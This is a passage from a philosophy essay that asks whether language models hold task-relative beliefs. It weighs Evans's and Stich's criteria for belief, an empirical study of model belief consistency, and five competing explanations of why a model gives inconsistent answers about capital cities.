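The results for weaker models don't clearly support premise 3 either. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief, because their decisions varied with the same hidden number in every framing, although their thresholds differed.

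These results cover only the cases in which a model gave a usable answer to all sixteen prompts. For the GPT-5.6 models, that was at least 99.4 per cent of cases in every domain, but for Llama 3.1 70B it was only 63 per cent of the Werewolf games. Leaving out unusable answers is reasonable, since most are probably failures of skill, but it makes the weaker models' behaviour look more regular than it was.

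The defender's best reply is that Smolin and Wilder's prompts supplied the relevant information, whereas premise 3 is more likely to be true of facts that a model has to recall from training. But the best evidence for this comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly from direct answers without reasoning. None of the studies described here tested the most capable models on a large set of facts and compared their answers to questions with plans that depend on the same facts. Premise 3 could well be true only of some models, or only of the answers a model gives without reasoning.

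Even if all three premises are true, they show only that we should mention the task when we want to predict what a model will do with certain facts. Someone who uses Lewis's rule for outright belief could accept that. The stronger claim, that a belief has no truth value until we name a task, needs the further premise that a belief attribution is complete only when it contains everything we need to predict the relevant behaviour. This premise is hard to accept, because we rarely meet that standard when we say what people believe.

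### Beliefs for every purpose

Some philosophers would object that whatever guides the invented model's trips is too narrow to be a belief. The philosopher Gareth Evans compared a man who believes that a food is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. The man can use his belief to protect himself, warn a friend or kill an enemy, depending on what else he believes and wants, while the rat just avoids the food. Evans concluded that a belief must be able to serve many different projects. If he is right, a state that guides only one task hardly counts as a belief.

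Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, draws a similar line between beliefs and the states that help to produce them, which he calls subdoxastic. He argues that beliefs, unlike these states, are accessible to consciousness and combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. Suppose a linguist unconsciously uses a rule of grammar whenever she speaks, and believes that if English has this rule, her rival's theory is false. She may still not conclude that the theory is false, because the rule that guides her speech doesn't interact with her beliefs about grammar.

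We can apply Stich's test of inference to the invented model without deciding whether it is conscious. If a state only makes the model book flights to Sydney, it resembles the linguist's rule, and we should say that the model believes the capital is Canberra and that something other than a belief controls its bookings. But suppose the user asks for a tour of the national parliament, and the model reasons that parliament sits in the capital and looks for it in Sydney. The state would then be combining with other beliefs, though only when the model plans trips.

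The two tests can also give conflicting results. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a post on the Brains Blog with the same title as Stich's paper, describes a hypothetical person who would consciously judge that a principle of grammar is true and believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but who isn't disposed to infer that he is. The principle is accessible to her but isolated from her other beliefs. Similarly, the invented model can report the fact about Canberra whenever someone asks but doesn't use it to choose a hotel. If isolation keeps the information about Sydney from counting as a belief, it is also some reason to doubt that the model believes the fact about Canberra.

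*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* makes a similar point about people who say one thing and do another. Intellectualists hold that these people's words express their real beliefs, because the states behind their words respond better to evidence or combine better with other beliefs. The paper replies that intellectualists overestimate the sophistication of the states behind speech and underestimate that of the states behind action. Both kinds of state meet these tests imperfectly, so they are equally good candidates for belief. Egan's cases support this reply, since people often have information they can use for some purposes but not others.

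Integration also comes in degrees. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a model's belief holds up against other propositions that the model doesn't disbelieve. The belief's stability is the share of these propositions that, if assumed true, would leave its probability above the threshold for belief. For example, a model may be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also think that Oslo might be in Sweden. If ten propositions are relevant and two of them would make the model give up its belief about Oslo, the stability of that belief is 0.8. Researchers could calculate this score separately for each task to see whether a belief is stable in quizzes but fragile in travel plans.

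Some of what models learn affects tasks very different from the ones they learned it on. Wu and colleagues used reactions to everyday events to train some models to see themselves as worthless and others to see themselves as worthy. They then tested whether the models trained to see themselves as worthless were less willing to state a need of their own. In four comparisons, the difference was 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 to 7.9 points for other pairs of negative and positive beliefs. We would expect this of a belief that serves many purposes. Other effects, such as lower confidence and a greater tendency to give up on hard problems, followed from any negative belief, so they don't show that the model was using a particular belief.

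Evans also proposed the generality constraint. If someone can think that Canberra is the capital, and can think of Sydney and of cold winters, she must also be able to think that Sydney is the capital and that Canberra has cold winters. Someone who could think of Canberra only as the capital wouldn't have a real idea of the city. The constraint covers what a system can think and leaves open which of its beliefs guide which actions. The invented model discusses both cities in many ways, so it may well satisfy the constraint and still book the wrong hotel. A state that affected only the name on a booking would be a more doubtful candidate for belief, because there would be no reason to think it was about a city and its status as a capital.

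These objections and the need to predict hidden answers both give the defender a reason to use only a few broad tasks. "For planning travel" covers flights, hotels, tours and advice about what to pack, so a state that guides all of them can combine with many other beliefs. If the task is only "for booking a flight on this website", a belief can do little beyond producing the booking.

### Five explanations of the same answers

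Task-relative belief is one of several competing explanations for a model's mixed answers. In the original example, the model fails on 20 countries only when it has to choose an answer. This example shows what each explanation predicts about a new choosing task, such as matching countries to capitals.

| Explanation | Answers on the new task | What else we should find |
|---|---|---|
| No belief | They follow whatever usually appears in similar text | Rewording the task to resemble another kind of text changes the answers |
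| One belief, noisily expressed | About 90 per cent are right, with errors on any of the countries | Different countries go wrong when we repeat the tasks |
| Several believers | The same 20 are wrong if the same believer answers | One believer gives matching answers on every task |
| Task-relative belief | The same 20 are wrong | One believer gives right answers when it produces them and wrong ones when it chooses |
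| In-between belief | No prediction until we describe the model's dispositions in more detail | Other typical signs of belief are mixed too |

Random errors wouldn't all fall on tasks that involve choosing and on the same 20 countries, so the example rules out a single belief with random errors. But a single belief of varying strength predicts the same failures as task-relative belief. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to find facts that the model gets right when choosing but wrong in other tasks.

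Someone who thinks models have no beliefs could explain the example by saying that quizzes often offer famous cities as wrong answers, and that the model has learned to associate those cities with the word "capital". She could test this by replacing Sydney with a small town. If the model then chooses Canberra, the famous name probably caused the error, but a single weak belief in the right answer would also explain this result. If the model believed, for the task of choosing, that the capital was Sydney, it would find no correct option on the new list, and it should also mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as false.

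*Tools agents and sycophantic things*, a post on LessWrong, recommends treating each conversation as a separate subject for the intentional stance. This is a practical way to predict a chatbot, and it avoids any conflict between answers from different conversations. But in the invented example, the researchers can predict what the model will do in a new conversation from what it did in earlier ones, so we still have to explain why one kind of task keeps producing instances with the same 20 mistakes. The several-believers explanation also requires two sets of 100 beliefs, 80 of which are the same in both. With task-relative belief, the model has those 80 beliefs outright and has separate ones only for the other 20 countries.

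Calling the model in between is compatible with most of these explanations, but it doesn't tell us on which tasks the model will fail.
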